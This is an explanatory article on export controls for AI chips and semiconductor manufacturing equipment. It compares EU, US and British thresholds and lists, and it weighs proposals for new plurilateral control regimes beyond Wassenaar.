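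The EU text gives two examples of chips that supposedly just reach its threshold of 6,000. One performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 750 × 8 is 6,000. The other performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the American threshold. Apparently someone adapted the American text and forgot to change the second example. If so, American drafting shaped the European control even though the EU chose a looser limit.

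The lower EU thresholds of November 2026 (a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 5.92) extended controls to some older chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of silicon in square millimeters. NVIDIA's A100 data-center chip, for example, has a TPP of about 4,990 and an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0. The EU list did not cover it in 2025 but did in 2026.

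| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Performance density | Main US thresholds (October 2023) | EU list, November 2025 | EU list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,290 | 8.7 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

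The newer EU entry does not cover the RTX 4090 because it applies only to chips designed for data centers. The H20 fell below the main US and EU thresholds, so the US had to restrict it separately.

The EU and American control lists now cover nearly the same data-center chips, but they apply to very different sales. When TSMC ships an AI chip from Taiwan to Shanghai, the American rule applies, but the European one doesn't because the chip never enters the EU. The EU list also doesn't cover a Chinese company renting the same chips in a Malaysian data center. Its direct effect is probably limited to chips that European companies make and chips that pass through European sellers or data centers.

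The EU list matters more for chipmaking tools, because Europe makes many of them. Wassenaar's lithography formula gives ASML's best immersion scanners a smallest feature of 50 nanometers, just outside the 45-nanometer limit. The EU replaced the constant 0.35 in that formula with 0.25:

smallest feature = 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometers

The scanners now meet that condition. To fall under the EU control, a scanner must also have an overlay error of 1.50 nanometers or less, which measures how accurately it lines up one layer of a chip with another. This excludes ASML's older 1970i and 1980i scanners, which the Netherlands still controls nationally. Other entries cover some etching tools, machines that deposit cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, and the masks and protective membranes for EUV lithography. In 2026 the EU added equipment for processing EUV's light-sensitive coatings, inspecting masks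 and cleaning individual wafers.

### Britain and Norway follow

Britain, though outside the EU, presented new regulations to Parliament on November 17, 2025, to align its controls with the EU changes, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025). The EU list had taken effect two days earlier, and the British regulations were due to take effect on December 16.

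The next British update, which was due on December 1, 2026, covers chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialized materials. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes these changes as part of Britain's "wider international commitments". The government presented the regulations to Parliament on November 3 (Mr. Sanctions, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026), more than two weeks before the EU published its own new list. The timing suggests that Britain was working from a shared plan rather than waiting to copy Brussels.

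Norway uses the EU list as part of its own export regulation, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicted that it would adopt the latest additions after the EU did. This should help smaller companies, which had struggled with conflicting national rules before the EU acted, according to the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

### Proposals for a new regime

Parallel adoption has no permanent committee, no agreed procedure and no way to settle disputes. Several organizations have proposed something more formal.

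After the US chip export rules of October 2022, CSIS proposed a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include chip producers outside the regime, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Its members would agree on a list of advanced technologies, share information, notify each other before exports and check buyers around the world. Its stated aim was to control exports to China's high-end chip industry.

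Two years later, CSIS reported support for smaller regimes, about the size of the G7, that would include important suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. It also reported that experts saw license exceptions like IEC as the future of export controls, because they create a regime in practice without requiring governments to negotiate one.

Technology Industries of Sweden and the Swedish Security and Defense Industry Association wanted the EU to establish a regime separate from Wassenaar. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mostly German engineering companies, wanted to keep Wassenaar's discussions but adopt proposals even if Russia vetoed them. The EU's method since 2025 has been close to what the VDMA wanted.

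| | Broad coalition | G7-sized regimes | License exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Suppliers inside and outside Wassenaar | A few major technology powers | Any country with equivalent controls |
| Purpose | Restrict China's advanced chip industry | Control critical technologies faster | Reward matching controls |
| Voting rule | None proposed | None proposed | None; BIS decides who qualifies |
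| Common licensing policy | Advance notice of exports, but no agreed refusals | Shared information, but no agreed refusals | None |
| Enforcement | Joint customs work and checks on buyers | Centralized controls, without details | A country can lose the exception |

It is odd that neither of the CSIS designs has a voting rule, because the veto is one of the main complaints about Wassenaar. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others (an invented number). The chance that nobody objects is 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of members:

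- 41 members (Wassenaar without Russia): 44%
- 27 members (the EU): 58%
- 10 members: 82%

If one member always objects, the chance of consensus is zero however small the group is. Leaving Russia out therefore makes a big difference, and shrinking the group further also helps. Real governments often object for the same reasons, so the gain from a smaller group is probably less than these figures suggest. A majority vote would reduce the problem without excluding anyone, but a government that lost the vote might ignore the result, since none of these proposals includes a way to force it to comply.

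A new regime could operate alongside the old one. American law requires the government to keep seeking a multilateral listing for the items in the September 2024 rule, even though the United States already controls them.

### Disagreement over China

The broad coalition CSIS proposes would immediately face European caution about openly targeting China. Some Europeans also worry that common controls could benefit American companies more than their own.

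Supporters can reply that governments don't need to agree about China to agree on a control list. The EU's new entries name no country, and all 27 members accepted them, although their relations with Beijing vary widely. The members could agree because the entries left so much undecided. If the Commission had asked for a common policy of refusing Chinese customers, it would probably have failed.

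### Missing suppliers

A small group can agree quickly but may leave out a country that makes the controlled product. South Korea and Taiwan were missing from BIS's December 2024 table, though they make most of the memory and logic chips in AI accelerators. CSIS considers existing groups such as AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, too narrow to cover critical technologies in general.

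Japan's trade ministry suggested in April 2024 that it could cooperate with governments outside Wassenaar, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. A country can also copy an export control list without joining a regime, as Taiwan does with the EU's. If Taiwan copies the EU's new entries too, TSMC will need a Taiwanese license to export powerful AI chips, which would do far more to control the supply than the same rule does in Europe.

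Pax Silica might bring more of these suppliers together. The US State Department launched the group in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Its first signatories included South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Japan, Britain and Australia. But its founding declaration is a nonbinding statement of shared aims, with no control list, voting procedure or common licensing policy. Members could discuss export controls within the group, but they would have to negotiate them separately.

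### Shared lists without shared refusals

Countries that control the same machine can still make different licensing decisions, as they can under Wassenaar. BIS presumes it will deny licenses to export the items in its September 2024 rule to China, but a country can qualify for the license exception while judging each application to export to China on its merits. An American toolmaker could therefore lose an order to a Japanese competitor even if Japan has an equivalent control.

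Supporters can fairly answer that a shared list is a necessary first step. Without one, the Japanese company might not need a license, and its government might never learn about the sale. A list also lets governments compare their decisions.

Governments could go further without giving each other the veto that CoCom members had. In the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological goods, a member is supposed to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. EU governments have a similar duty to consult each other about refused exports of dual-use goods. Under both rules, the second government can still approve the sale, but it has to explain its decision to the first, which makes it harder for one country to quietly supply what another has refused. A plurilateral chip regime could adopt the same rule.

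A shared control list can also lead states to refuse the same exports, as it has in the EU's sanctions on Russia. These ban the sale of goods on the EU's common dual-use list, with limited exceptions, so the chip entries added in November 2026 came under the ban the day they took effect. The EU has no equivalent ban for China.
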